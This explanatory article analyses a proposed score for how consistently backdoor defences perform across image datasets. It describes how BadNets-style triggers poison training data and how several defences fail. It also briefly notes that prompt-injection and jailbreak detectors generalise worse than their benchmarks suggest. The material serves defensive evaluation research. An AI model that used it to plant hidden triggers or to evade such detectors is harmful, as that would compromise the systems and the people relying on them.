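# Measuring how consistently machine-learning defences perform across datasets

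## What does it mean for a defence to work equally well on different datasets?

In machine-learning security, a defence is a method for stopping an attacker from making a model misbehave. Researchers usually test a new defence on a few public datasets. They attack models trained on each one, apply the defence, and count how many attacks still succeed. The counts can differ a great deal between datasets, and a defence that works on small pictures of handwritten digits may fail on photographs. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a single number for measuring this variation, the mean absolute difference score, and computes it for defences against backdoor attacks. The score is the average distance between attack success on each dataset and the mean attack success across datasets. "SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security.

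### Backdoor attacks and defences

A backdoor attack makes a model behave normally until an input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker has chosen. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated one using 8,612 images of American traffic signs, divided into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The researchers copied some of the training images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the stop signs in the copies, and relabelled those signs as speed limits. They then trained a model on the original images and the altered copies together. Its accuracy on ordinary images averaged 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model without the backdoor, but it classified stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the model classified it as a speed-limit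 sign with 95% confidence.

Two of these measures recur throughout the field. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. For a backdoor, this is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's class, here 90.3%. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unattacked inputs that the model classifies correctly, here 89.3%. High clean accuracy hides the attack, since an owner who tests the model on ordinary images sees nothing wrong.

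A defence needs to be judged on both attack success rate and clean accuracy. If a defence damages the sign reader so badly that it labels every image "warning", the attack success rate falls to zero because the model no longer mistakes stop signs for speed limits, but it no longer recognises stop signs either. A defence that changes nothing preserves clean accuracy but leaves the backdoor in place. Many papers still omit one of these measures. Among the defence papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed, about 65% of those at AI conferences reported attack success and about 48% reported clean accuracy. At security conferences, the figures were about 80% and 39%. Some of these omissions may be justified, since methods that only flag suspicious images or models have their own measures, such as the rate of false alarms.

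Defences also differ in when they act. Before training, a defender can search the data for poisoned examples and remove them. During training, a defender can change the procedure so that the model does not learn the trigger. After training, a defender can examine the model and try to remove the backdoor, for instance by deleting the neurons that respond to the trigger. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of attacks and defences, treats screening inputs while a model is in use as a separate stage, but the survey by Abad and colleagues counts it as acting after training. Nearly 60% of the defences in that survey act after training and 33% during it.

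A defence at any stage relies on some regularity that separates poisoned examples from clean ones, and that regularity may be stronger in one dataset than in another. Anti-Backdoor Learning, for example, acts during training and relies on the observation that a model's error drops much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones in the early rounds. In the version that BackdoorBench uses, the method sets aside 1% of the training examples as poisoned on this basis and later trains the model to unlearn them. The 1% is a hyperparameter, a setting that the user chooses rather than one learned from data. The errors may not separate as clearly for a thousand kinds of photograph as for ten digits, and 1% may not be a good choice for both.

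### MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K

For their own experiments Abad and colleagues chose three image datasets of very different difficulty.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Training images | Held-out images | Clean accuracy, no attack or defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | grey handwritten digits, 28×28 pixels | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 | 98.1–99.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | small colour pictures, 32×32 pixels | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 72.4–91.1% |
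| ImageNet-1K | photographs | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 150,000 | 57.7–82.4% |

The accuracy column gives the lowest and highest results that Abad and colleagues obtained with four common model architectures, three convolutional networks and one vision transformer. The lowest figure for ImageNet-1K looks too low. It comes from the ResNet-18 network, which scored at least six points higher under attack in the same comparison (63.8% to 65.2%), and an attack should not improve a model by that much. This figure does not affect the order of the datasets.

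MNIST has been close to solved for years. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, lists error rates as low as 0.23% and recommends the data to people who want to try out methods with little preparation. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and far fewer examples of each. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* gives 500 training images per class, and some classes are similar, such as maple, oak and willow trees. ImageNet-1K has the most classes and by far the most data. ImageNet lists between 732 and 1,300 training images per class.

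These differences make it hard to say what counts as the same test on all three datasets. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered, and 1% is one of the most common rates in the literature. On MNIST, 1% is 600 images, about a tenth of one digit's examples. On CIFAR-100 it is 500 images, the size of a whole class, and on ImageNet-1K it is about 12,800, or roughly ten whole classes. An attacker who may not change labels can poison only images that already belong to the target class, so a 1% rate is easy to reach on MNIST but impossible on ImageNet-1K.

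### What "it generalises" can mean

A researcher who writes that a defence generalises may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

**The same settings work on new data.** Here somebody applies the defence to another dataset without changing its hyperparameters, which are usually the defaults in its authors' code. An engineer who downloads a defence and runs it does much the same. Wu, Chen and colleagues, in the *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* (2022), gave two reasons for testing defences in roughly this way. First, most methods have several hyperparameters, the original papers seldom offer a rule for setting them, and good values may vary with the dataset, so a separate search for every case would take too much computing. Second, even with unlimited computing, the best result after a search would not help a user who has no rule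 for finding those settings. They concluded that sensitivity to settings should count as part of a method's performance. They departed slightly from this approach on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where they ran the unlearning step of Anti-Backdoor Learning for 4 passes through the data instead of 20 and doubled the length of two other steps.

The same issue arises for detectors that screen a language model's input for prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in material the model will read) and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round the model's safety rules). These detectors score each text and raise an alarm if the score is above a threshold. *Gate AI* (2026) reports that published evaluations often tune this threshold separately for each dataset. It instead uses one threshold for all 16 of its benchmarks, set so that at most 1% of harmless inputs raise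 a false alarm. Testing with a single threshold is more informative because a deployed detector normally receives mixed traffic, with no label showing which benchmark each text resembles.

**The method works once somebody retunes it.** This is a weaker claim about the defence as it stands, and it leaves open how the retuning happens. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) examined this problem in a neighbouring field, which studies algorithms meant to predict well on kinds of data absent from their training. They argued that an algorithm is incomplete without a strategy for choosing its hyperparameters, and that choosing them by looking at results on the test data is not valid benchmarking. They then compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, trying 20 random settings for each algorithm and each test case. Ordinary training, which minimises the average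 error over all the training data, did as well as the specialised methods or better. Some published advantages had therefore probably come from the choice of network and from uneven tuning.

This point matters more for backdoors. To tune a defence until attack success falls, a defender has to measure attack success, which requires inputs containing the trigger. A real defender does not know the trigger, but can usually measure clean accuracy, because the standard assumption is that defenders have a small set of trustworthy, unaltered examples. A researcher who planted the backdoor can search for settings that defeat it on each new dataset. Finding them shows that such settings exist, but not that someone without the trigger could have found them.

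**For a defence that learns from examples of attacks, it can mean that a detector trained on some datasets also works on datasets it was not trained on.** Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested this with detectors of malicious prompts and a collection of 18 datasets. In the ordinary test, the test prompts were new but came from the same datasets as the training prompts. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, Fomin trained a detector on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. For one typical detector, the chance of ranking a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one was 0.996 in the ordinary test and 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test. The ordinary test overstates how well a detector works on new datasets because the detector can score well by learning what each training dataset looks like, for instance that text laid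 out like an office email is safe. Datasets that are entirely malicious or entirely harmless make this shortcut easier, but they do not explain the gap, because Fomin still found a difference of 12.5 percentage points between the tests on five datasets that mix the two kinds of prompt.

Backdoor defences mostly do not face this last test, because a user runs them afresh on each dataset and carries over nothing learned from another. The mean absolute difference score applies to the claim about fixed settings, because Abad and colleagues left every defence at its default settings and changed the dataset. The score measures how consistent a defence is, not how effective, so a defence that let every attack through on all three datasets would get a perfect score.

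### Why researchers wanted a measure

Abad and colleagues arrived at the score by surveying 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences. They recorded how each paper tested its method. Papers usually used three datasets and rarely more than six. CIFAR-10, which has the same kind of tiny images as CIFAR-100 but only ten classes, was by far the most popular. ImageNet-1K appeared in about 20% of the papers.

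In the introduction, Abad and colleagues write that over 73% of defences "are evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10". In the conclusion, they write that 73% "evaluate only on MNIST or CIFAR-10", which rules out any paper that also used a harder dataset. If 73% of papers had used only these two datasets, at most 27% could have used three. Either one or two would then have been a more common number of datasets than three, which contradicts their other counts. The introduction's wording is therefore more reliable, and it means that roughly three quarters of the defences were tested on at least one of the two easy datasets, often alongside others.

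The ImageNet-1K figure is the more informative of the two because it implies that about four in five papers contain no test on that dataset (a few of them for the good reason that they defend models of text or other data). Readers cannot tell whether the untested defences would work there. Testing on three datasets also shows little if all three are small and easy, so Abad and colleagues recommend using more datasets of varied difficulty. They also found that researchers had mostly chosen their hyperparameters by experiment, with no clear strategy for an unfamiliar case. Somebody who wants to use a published defence on new data therefore often has no result for data of that kind and no guidance on how to adjust the settings.

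Wu and colleagues had already complained in 2024 that researchers tested new methods on too few models and datasets, and their benchmark supplied 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence across four datasets. Their earlier supplement had examined the effect of the dataset directly, using one network and a poisoning rate of 5%. Two defences, both of which look for poisoned examples in the model's internal representations, were relatively steady across the four datasets. Wu and colleagues reported that the effectiveness of the rest could fluctuate widely against particular attacks. They presented these results as bar charts with a paragraph of description, but eight attacks, nine defences and four datasets make 288 attack success rates, which is too many to rank the defences for steadiness by eye. Abad and colleagues' score reduces each defence's results to one figure, so the defences can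 be ranked by comparing those figures.

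## How is the mean absolute difference score calculated?

Abad and colleagues run each experiment, a combination of attack, model and poisoning rate, on every dataset. To calculate the score, they find how far each experiment's attack success rates lie from their mean, then average the results over all the experiments.

### The formula

In slightly simpler notation than Abad and colleagues use, a defence's mean attack success rate across datasets in experiment $e$ is

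$$\mu_e = \frac{a_{e,1} + a_{e,2} + \dots + a_{e,n}}{n}$$

and the defence's mean absolute difference score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|a_{e,i}-\mu_e\right|\right)$$

Here $a_{e,i}$ is the attack success rate on dataset $i$ with the defence in place, $n$ is the number of datasets (three in this study) and $m$ is the number of experiments, which is at most 80 (five attacks × four model architectures × four poisoning rates). The vertical bars denote absolute value, so a dataset 20 percentage points below the mean adds as much to the score as one 20 points above it. A lower score means that the defence is more consistent.

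The formula does not include clean accuracy. It weights every experiment equally, so attacks tested at more poisoning rates have more influence on the result. The researchers tested Narcissus, the only attack in their set that leaves the labels unchanged, at fewer rates than the others, so it would count for less.

### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. They show the attack success rates, in per cent, that remain after one defence in two experiments.

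| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Mean | Average distance from the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment A | 10 | 20 | 60 | 30 | 20.0 |
| Experiment B | 40 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 13.3 |

In experiment A, the three rates lie 20, 10 and 30 points from their mean of 30, an average distance of 20 points. In experiment B, they lie 20, 10 and 10 points from their mean of 20, an average distance of 13.3 points. The score is the mean of these two averages, 16.7 points.

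The score's name is a little misleading. Statisticians normally use "mean absolute difference" for the average distance between pairs of values, also called Gini's mean difference. Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014), in *On the efficiency of Gini's mean difference*, distinguish it from the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance from a central value. Abad and colleagues' formula gives a mean absolute deviation, and they call it that in the sentence introducing the formula. The pairs in experiment A differ by 10, 40 and 50 points, an average of 33.3, and those in experiment B by 30, 30 and 0, an average of 20. Someone who wrote the code from the name alone would average these two results and report 26.7 for this defence instead of 16.7.

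"Mean absolute deviation" is also ambiguous, because some statisticians, including Gerstenberger and Vogel, measure the distances from the median, the middle value. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* calls the median "the natural origin" because no other starting point gives a smaller average distance. Experiment B would score 10 points rather than 13.3 if measured from the median.

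The formula also needs a result for every dataset in every experiment, and Abad and colleagues did not always have one. Runs on ImageNet-1K often hit a time limit of 10 or 24 hours, and some failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory. The definition includes no rule for missing results, and the choice of rule can change the score considerably. If the defence had crashed on dataset 3 in experiment A, for example, it would look more consistent under either of two simple rules. Averaging over the other two datasets would give 5 points for that experiment instead of 20, and the score would fall from 16.7 to 9.2. Dropping experiment A would lower the score to 13.3.

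### Why the order of averaging matters

Averaging the experiments first, so that each dataset has one attack success rate, gives too low a score. In the example, the three rates would be 25, 15 and 35, with a mean of 25. Their distances from that mean are 0, 10 and 10, which average 6.7 points, well under half of the proper score.

The difference comes from deviations that cancel. The table below gives them with their signs, negative for a rate below its experiment's mean.

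| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment A | −20 | −10 | +30 |
| Experiment B | +20 | −10 | −10 |
| Average with signs | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| Average without signs | 20 | 10 | 20 |

On dataset 1, the defence did better than its average in experiment A and worse by the same amount in experiment B, so averaging the deviations before taking absolute values gives zero and makes the dataset look typical. On dataset 3, the two deviations partly cancel. On dataset 2, they have the same sign, so the order of the two steps makes no difference.

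Averaging first never gives a higher score than the formula. The deviation of a dataset's averaged rate is the average of its signed deviations, and the absolute value of an average is never greater than the average of the absolute values. The two methods give the same score only if no dataset is above the mean in some experiments and below it in others. If a defence stops one attack completely on dataset 1 and not at all on dataset 2, and does the reverse with a second attack, both datasets average 50%. Averaging first then gives a score of zero, while the formula gives 50, the highest score possible.

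Abad and colleagues' order seems better for somebody choosing a defence, because an attacker uses a particular attack, not an average of several. However, averaging first would also cancel random differences between training runs, which push the score up in the published formula.

The order also limits what a reader can work out from published charts. Most charts in Abad and colleagues' paper show attack success averaged over many experiments, such as all attacks and poisoning rates for one architecture. A score computed from these averages is a lower bound on the real score only if the same experiments succeeded on every dataset.

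### With three datasets, the most distant one decides the score

Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the total distance above the mean equals the total distance below it. *Mean absolute deviations about the mean, the cut norm and taxicab correspondence* (Choulakian and Abou Samra, 2020) uses this fact to show that no single value can contribute more than half of the total distance from the mean. The paper uses the term "heavyweight" for a value that contributes exactly half.

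With three datasets there is always a heavyweight. Unless all the rates are equal, one dataset lies alone on its side of the mean, and its distance has to balance the distances of the other two. (If one rate falls exactly on the mean, the other two are equally far from it.) The three distances therefore add up to twice the largest one, and dividing by three gives

$$\text{average distance} = \tfrac{2}{3} \times \text{largest distance}$$

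In experiment A, the largest distance is 30 points, and two thirds of that is 20. In experiment B, the largest distance is 20 points, and two thirds of that is 13.3.

The individual rates on the other two datasets don't affect the score as long as their total stays the same. Rates of 10, 20 and 60 give 20 points, and so do 0, 30 and 60, or 15, 15 and 60. A defence that stopped every attack on one dataset and let 30% through on another would therefore get the same score as one that let 15% through on both.

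The score also does not show whether the rate farthest from the mean is above or below it. Rates of 10, 10 and 40 describe a defence that is weak on one dataset, and rates of 40, 40 and 10 describe one that is weak on two, but both give a score of 13.3. A reader also needs the separate rates to identify which dataset is the odd one out.

The identity holds within each experiment, but the most distant dataset can differ between experiments, as it does between A and B. The full score is two thirds of the average of each experiment's largest distance. With four or more datasets, the identity may not hold. For example, rates of 0, 0, 100 and 100 each contribute a quarter of the total.

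### How high the score can go

Attack success rates lie between 0 and 100%, so no defence can score higher than 44.4 on three datasets. The score is highest when one rate is 100 and the other two are 0, or the reverse. The mean of 100, 0 and 0 is 33.3, so the largest distance from the mean is 66.7, and the score is two thirds of that.

For other numbers of datasets, the score is again highest when every rate is either 0 or 100, because moving a rate further from the mean never reduces the average distance. If a share $p$ of the datasets are at 100 and the rest at 0, the average distance is $200\,p(1-p)$. The maximum is 50 points, reached when half the datasets are at each end. An odd number of datasets cannot split in half, so the maximum is slightly lower, at 44.4 for three and 48 for five.

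A more important limit depends on how effective the defence is. van Eekelen, den Hertog and van Leeuwaarden (2019), in *MAD dispersion measure makes extremal queue analysis simple*, studied the most extreme distributions that have a given mean and a given mean absolute deviation. These distributions take only three values, namely the lowest possible value, the mean and the highest possible value. The probability of the middle value cannot be negative, and for rates between 0 and 100 with mean $\mu$ this implies

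$$\text{mean absolute deviation} \le \frac{2\mu(100-\mu)}{100}$$

The limit is 50 when the mean attack success rate is 50%, but only 18 when it is 10% or 90%.

With three datasets there is a tighter and simpler limit. No rate can exceed three times the mean, because the other two cannot be negative, so no rate can be more than $2\mu$ from the mean. The mean absolute difference can be at most two thirds of that, or $\tfrac{4}{3}\mu$. This limit holds in every experiment, so it also holds for the overall score. For example, a defence that lets through 3% of attacks on average cannot score above 4. The same argument applies to the rate of failed attacks, so a defence that lets through 97% cannot score above 4 either.

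A low score is therefore partly automatic for any defence with very low or very high attack success. Attack success has to be between these extremes for a low score to show that the defence behaved similarly on datasets where it could have behaved differently. For example, a score of 4 is informative for a defence that lets half the attacks through, but gives almost no information about one that lets nearly all of them through.

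If every attack success rate in an experiment rises by the same number of points, the score doesn't change, because the mean rises by that amount too. Rates of 10, 20 and 60 therefore give the same score as 40, 50 and 90, although any user would prefer the first set. If every rate halves, the score halves too. Halving the rates of 10, 20 and 60 would thus improve the score, even though the rate on the worst dataset would still be six times the rate on the best.

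### The standard deviation and the range

The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. A simpler measure is the range, the highest rate minus the lowest. The table compares these measures on four invented sets of rates, including the two from the worked example.

| Attack success rates (%) | Mean absolute deviation | Standard deviation | Range | Average difference between pairs |
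| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 20, 60 | 20.0 | 21.6 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 40, 10, 10 | 13.3 | 14.1 | 30 | 20.0 |
| 0, 30, 60 | 20.0 | 24.5 | 60 | 40.0 |
| 0, 0, 55 | 24.4 | 25.9 | 55 | 36.7 |

The measures can rank defences differently. A defence with values of 0, 30 and 60 on three datasets has a larger range than one with 0, 0 and 55, but a smaller mean absolute deviation. With three datasets, the average difference between pairs always gives the same order as the range, because it is two thirds of the range.

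With only three datasets, though, the measures cannot drift far apart. The standard deviation is always between 1.06 and 1.22 times the mean absolute deviation. These limits still apply after averaging over experiments, so replacing one with the other could reverse the order of two defences only if their scores were within about 15% of each other. (Statistical software often divides by one less than the number of values when it computes a standard deviation. With three datasets this makes every figure 22% larger and leaves the order unchanged.)

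The range is between 2.25 and 3 times the mean absolute deviation, so a score of 10 means that the gap between a defence's best and worst datasets averaged between 22.5 and 30 points. In the worked example, the score of 16.7 corresponds to gaps of 50 and 30 points, which average 40.

Statisticians have argued for over a century about whether to square the distances. The main argument for not squaring them is that the result is easier to understand. Gorard, in *Introducing the mean absolute deviation 'effect' size*, gives the whole numbers from 0 to 19 as an example. Their mean absolute deviation is 5, which is how far a number lies from the mean on average, while their standard deviation is 5.77, which has no such simple interpretation. This argument applies well to attack success rates, since a reader can check a mean absolute deviation by eye.

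Squaring also gives distant values extra weight, which is why *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* (Roos, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2020) describes the mean absolute deviation as potentially more robust. The advantage is small with three datasets, because the most distant one always accounts for half of the total absolute distance and between half and two thirds of the total squared distance. The difference grows with more datasets. If a defence stops every attack on nine datasets and none on a tenth, the mean absolute deviation is 18 and the standard deviation is 30. The tenth dataset accounts for half of the total absolute distance and 90% of the total squared distance.

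A security researcher may not want a measure that is less sensitive to extreme values. Statisticians often worry about such values because they may be measurement errors, but a dataset on which a defence fails completely may be the most important result in the study. The mean absolute deviation in the example above is the same as for a defence that lets through 32% of attacks on five datasets and 68% on the other five, and a user would surely want to know which defence they had. The standard deviation distinguishes the two (30 against 18), as does the range (100 against 36).

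*An Introduction to the theory of statistics* advises students to use the standard deviation unless they have a definite reason not to, though it concedes that squaring and then taking a root "seems a little involved". One long-standing reason to prefer the standard deviation is efficiency, or how precisely a measure calculated from a sample estimates the spread of the population. In 1920, the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that the standard deviation was more efficient than the mean absolute deviation, which the astronomer Arthur Eddington had found better for real observations.

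Both were partly right. Gerstenberger and Vogel put the efficiency of the mean absolute deviation at 88% of the standard deviation's when data follow a normal distribution exactly, so it needs about 14% more data for the same precision. But they also calculate that fewer than two observations in a thousand from a distribution three times as wide are enough to remove the standard deviation's advantage.

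Gorard also argues that the mean absolute deviation is more efficient even for evenly spread data. He drew 1,000 samples of ten numbers between 0 and 19 and found that the sample mean absolute deviations scattered slightly less than the sample standard deviations (1.020 against 1.025). This comparison is unfair because the mean absolute deviation is itself smaller than the standard deviation. Relative to the quantities they estimate, the scatter is about 20% for the mean absolute deviation and 18% for the standard deviation, so the standard deviation did better. Gerstenberger and Vogel, who correct for size, also find the standard deviation clearly more efficient on evenly spread data.

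Little of this bears on Abad and colleagues' choice of measure. Efficiency matters when the data are a random sample, as Gorard stresses, but Abad and colleagues deliberately picked MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K for their differences. Their score describes those three datasets, and the simpler measure is a reasonable choice for that purpose.

The standard deviation does have one practical advantage here, which is that its square, the variance, adds up across independent sources of variation. Van Eekelen and colleagues suggest that this may be why researchers in their own field, the study of queues, usually use variance, although they regard mean absolute deviation as equally adequate. If differences between datasets and differences between training runs are independent, a researcher can estimate the variance from each and subtract one from the other. Absolute deviations do not add up in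 this way, so a researcher cannot simply subtract the contribution of chance from a mean absolute difference score. Abad and colleagues recommend reporting the standard deviation, among other measures, for repeated runs of the same experiment. Readers have to convert that figure before comparing it with the score. For normally distributed results, a standard deviation of 10 points corresponds to a mean absolute deviation of about 8.

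## What did the score show when it was first applied?

Abad and colleagues found that attack success against most defences depended heavily on the dataset. Only three defences scored near zero, and none is usable on ImageNet-1K. Two ruin the model's accuracy there, and the third does not finish running.

### The attacks, the models and the defences

The researchers used four models (ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16) and five attacks that hide the trigger in different ways. BadNets pastes a patch onto the image, as in the stop-sign experiment. Blended mixes a faint second picture into the whole image, WaNet bends the image slightly, and AdvDoor adds a pattern computed to push any image towards the attacker's class. Narcissus leaves every label unchanged.

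Abad and colleagues poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. The 1% and 5% rates are common, while 0.5% represents a subtle attack and 20% an obvious one. They ran all the defences at their default settings and included tests with no poisoning to see how each defence affects a clean model.

Abad and colleagues count 16 defences in their abstract but 15 in their discussion, possibly because two of them, I-BAU and BAN, share a row in their list. They used three of the 16 (Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN) only to judge whether a model contains a backdoor. This gives no attack success rate, so the score does not apply to these three. The charts of attack success cover the other 13. In a separate test on ten poisoned models, the three tended to detect BadNets and AdvDoor when those attacks had worked, but missed Narcissus.

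The study reports 2,798 successful runs, each applying one defence to one model on one dataset, which took more than 170 days of computing. Four attacks at five rates (counting zero) and Narcissus at three make 23 cases. Testing 13 defences in every case, across four models and three datasets, would require 3,588 runs. By this count, more than a fifth of the runs are missing. Some are missing because the defence crashed or ran out of time, and others because the attack did not work on a particular dataset, so there was nothing to defend against.

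### The three lowest scores

Abad and colleagues plot the scores in a chart but do not give the values in the text. They describe the variation across datasets as significant and conclude that most defences do not give general protection outside the conditions of their original papers. The three exceptions, with scores "nearing zero", are I-BAU, Trap and Replace, and PDB. The researchers then examine these three defences' results on ImageNet-1K and withdraw most of their positive assessment.

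I-BAU searches for small changes to images that make the model misclassify them, then trains the model to resist those changes. On ImageNet-1K, its average clean accuracy was between 1.0% and 2.1% at every poisoning rate. It was 1.2% even with no attack, so the defence itself caused the low accuracy. Attack success stayed below 5%, but that protection has little value when the model misclassifies almost every clean image.

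Trap and Replace tries to confine the backdoor to a small part of the network, which it then replaces. Abad and colleagues write that its clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K also fell to zero or near it, but their results by poisoning rate show averages between 12.4% and 14.7%. Guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so at least some of these models did better than chance. An average of 14% could mean that all four architectures did badly, or that one kept most of its accuracy while the other three lost everything, and neither result would justify deploying the defence.

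PDB plants a second backdoor, controlled by the defender, that is meant to override the attacker's. It was among the best defences on the two smaller datasets. In the comparison of architectures on MNIST, it kept clean accuracy around 99% and attack success below 10%. On CIFAR-100, at a poisoning rate of 5%, clean accuracy was 62.2% and attack success was 22.0%. It has no results on ImageNet-1K because it did not finish within the ten-hour limit.

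PDB's score therefore depends on how the researchers handled the missing dataset. Suppose attack success at 5% poisoning was 10% on MNIST, a round figure, and 22% on CIFAR-100. Leaving out ImageNet-1K gives an average distance of 6 points. Counting the failure on ImageNet-1K as 100% attack success gives 37.3, close to the maximum of 44.4. PDB could score near zero only if the researchers left the dataset out or entered a low attack success rate for it.

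Leaving ImageNet-1K out of the score rewards a defence for failing on the hardest dataset. Two other defences, AIBD and incompatibility clustering, also failed to finish on ImageNet-1K, so their scores have the same problem. It would be better to give such defences no score, or to print the number of datasets used beside each score.

### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K compared

The separate attack success rates and clean accuracies are more informative than the scores. The table gives their averages at a 5% poisoning rate for PDB and for seven defences with results on both of the harder datasets. All figures are percentages except those in the last column, which gives the difference between the two attack success rates in percentage points.

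| Defence | CIFAR-100: attack success | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: attack success | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy | Gap in attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trap and Replace | 17.9 | 53.3 | 11.0 | 14.4 | 6.9 |
| Scale-Up | 78.0 | 61.2 | 87.1 | 19.0 | 9.1 |
| BadExpert | 87.9 | 82.2 | 69.0 | 76.9 | 18.9 |
| I-BAU | 25.9 | 38.6 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 21.5 |
| NAD | 20.5 | 61.8 | 50.0 | 0.1 | 29.5 |
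| CBD | 13.2 | 46.4 | 58.9 | 30.5 | 45.7 |
| Metasift | 47.5 | 12.2 | 0.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| PDB | 22.0 | 62.2 | none | none | none |

Metasift, which searches the training data for a subset that can be trusted to be clean, has the largest gap and is the only defence here that works on ImageNet-1K. It cut attack success there to 0.5% and kept clean accuracy at 71.1%, and Abad and colleagues report that it did about as well on all four architectures. It is the best choice in this table for classifying photographs, but a user who chose the most consistent defence would avoid it.

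Metasift performed poorly on CIFAR-100, where its clean accuracy was only 12.2%. Accuracy was almost as low with no poisoning, at 12.6%, so the attack did not cause the problem. Attack success on CIFAR-100 also rose steeply with the poisoning rate, from 8.3% at the lowest rate to 68.3% at the highest, while on ImageNet-1K it never passed 1.4%. The gap in attack success between the two datasets therefore grew from 8 points to 67, so Metasift's score depends a good deal on which poisoning rates the researchers included.

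Scale-Up has one of the smallest gaps between datasets, but it stops few attacks. It screens images while the model is in use by multiplying their pixel values and checking whether the model's answer stays the same, as it tends to when a trigger is present. Attack success was 78.0% on CIFAR-100 and 87.1% on ImageNet-1K. The small gap is partly due to the poisoning rate used. At a rate of 0.5%, attack success was 48.6% and 78.9%, a gap of 30 points.

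BadExpert also screens images while the model is in use. It kept more accuracy on clean images than any other defence in the table, but it let through most of the attacks on both datasets.

CBD first trains a model that is meant to absorb the backdoor, then trains another to learn only what the first one missed. Its results show why the order of averaging matters. At a poisoning rate of 5%, attack success was 46 points higher on ImageNet-1K than on CIFAR-100. At 20%, it was 36 points lower (1.3% against 37.8%), and it was also lower at the two smallest rates. Averaged over the four rates, CBD let through about 32% of attacks on CIFAR-100 and 27% on ImageNet-1K, which looks consistent, but the gap at each rate averaged about 28 points. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since Abad and colleagues repeated their runs in only one setting.

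I-BAU's results are inconsistent with a score near zero. A gap of 21.5 points between two of the three datasets means an average distance of at least 7.2, whatever the MNIST result, and the gap was larger at the other three poisoning rates. The most likely explanation is that the averages for the two datasets cover different attacks. AdvDoor worked on CIFAR-100 but not on ImageNet-1K, and the ImageNet-1K averages seem to leave it out. If I-BAU stopped three attacks on CIFAR-100 but not AdvDoor, its average there would be about 25%, close to the actual 25.9%. A score based only on experiments with results on every dataset would exclude AdvDoor and could be much lower.

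The mix of attacks also changes with the poisoning rate. On CIFAR-100, average attack success against PDB fell from 36.7% to 22.0% when the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 5%, and NAD shows a similar drop. More poisoning should not make attacks easier to stop. But Narcissus, one of the hardest attacks to stop, cannot poison more than 1% of CIFAR-100, so the 5% average must exclude it. PDB and NAD reduced attack success to 1% or less against simpler triggers on CIFAR-100. The defences that did best against Narcissus, such as Metasift and AIBD, did so by cutting clean accuracy below 10%.

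On MNIST, the choice between BadNets, Blended and WaNet hardly mattered. PDB and NAD held all three attacks to between 10% and 18%, with clean accuracy of 92% or more. A researcher who tested only on MNIST would have little reason to suspect that the trigger type could be decisive on other data.

### Why a collapsed model can score 0% or 100%

NAD fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data, then trains the original to match the copy's attention patterns (the parts of an image the copy responds to most strongly). Abad and colleagues rate it the best defence overall on CIFAR-100. But on ImageNet-1K, the model's accuracy on clean images after NAD was 0.1% at every poisoning rate, including zero.

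A model gets that figure if it gives the same answer for every image, because with 1,000 classes of equal size the answer is right for one image in 1,000. Such a collapsed model has no working backdoor, because the trigger does not change its output. Its attack success rate is still 100% if the class it always gives is the attacker's, and 0% if it is any other class, as with the sign reader that labelled every image "warning". The model is equally useless in both cases, and neither rate measures how well the defence removed the backdoor.

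Abad and colleagues do not discuss this effect, but their results for NAD strongly suggest it. With no poisoning, NAD's attack success on ImageNet-1K was 50.0%, even though the models had no trigger to learn. Seven of the other nine defences with ImageNet-1K results had attack success of 0.1% or less in the same test. The simplest explanation is that half of NAD's models had collapsed onto the attacker's class and the other half onto something else.

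The exact values support this. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, NAD's attack success was 42.9%, or three sevenths. Reback, another defence with a clean accuracy of 0.1% throughout, had an attack success of 62.5% (five eighths) with no poisoning and 57.1% (four sevenths) at three of the other rates. An average over seven or eight runs gives such fractions when every run is either 0% or 100%. The sevenths also imply that results are missing, because there were four architectures and the number of runs in a complete set would be a multiple of four, which neither 7 nor 14 is.

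It is less obvious why so many models would predict the attacker's class rather than one of the 999 others. The cause may be a numerical failure. If training goes so badly that a model's outputs are no longer valid numbers, common software returns the first class on the list as the answer, and researchers often use that class as the attacker's target. This is a guess, but it would explain why the result appears without any poisoning.

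Anti-Backdoor Learning, the method that sets aside suspicious training examples and later unlearns them, gives an even stranger set of results on ImageNet-1K.

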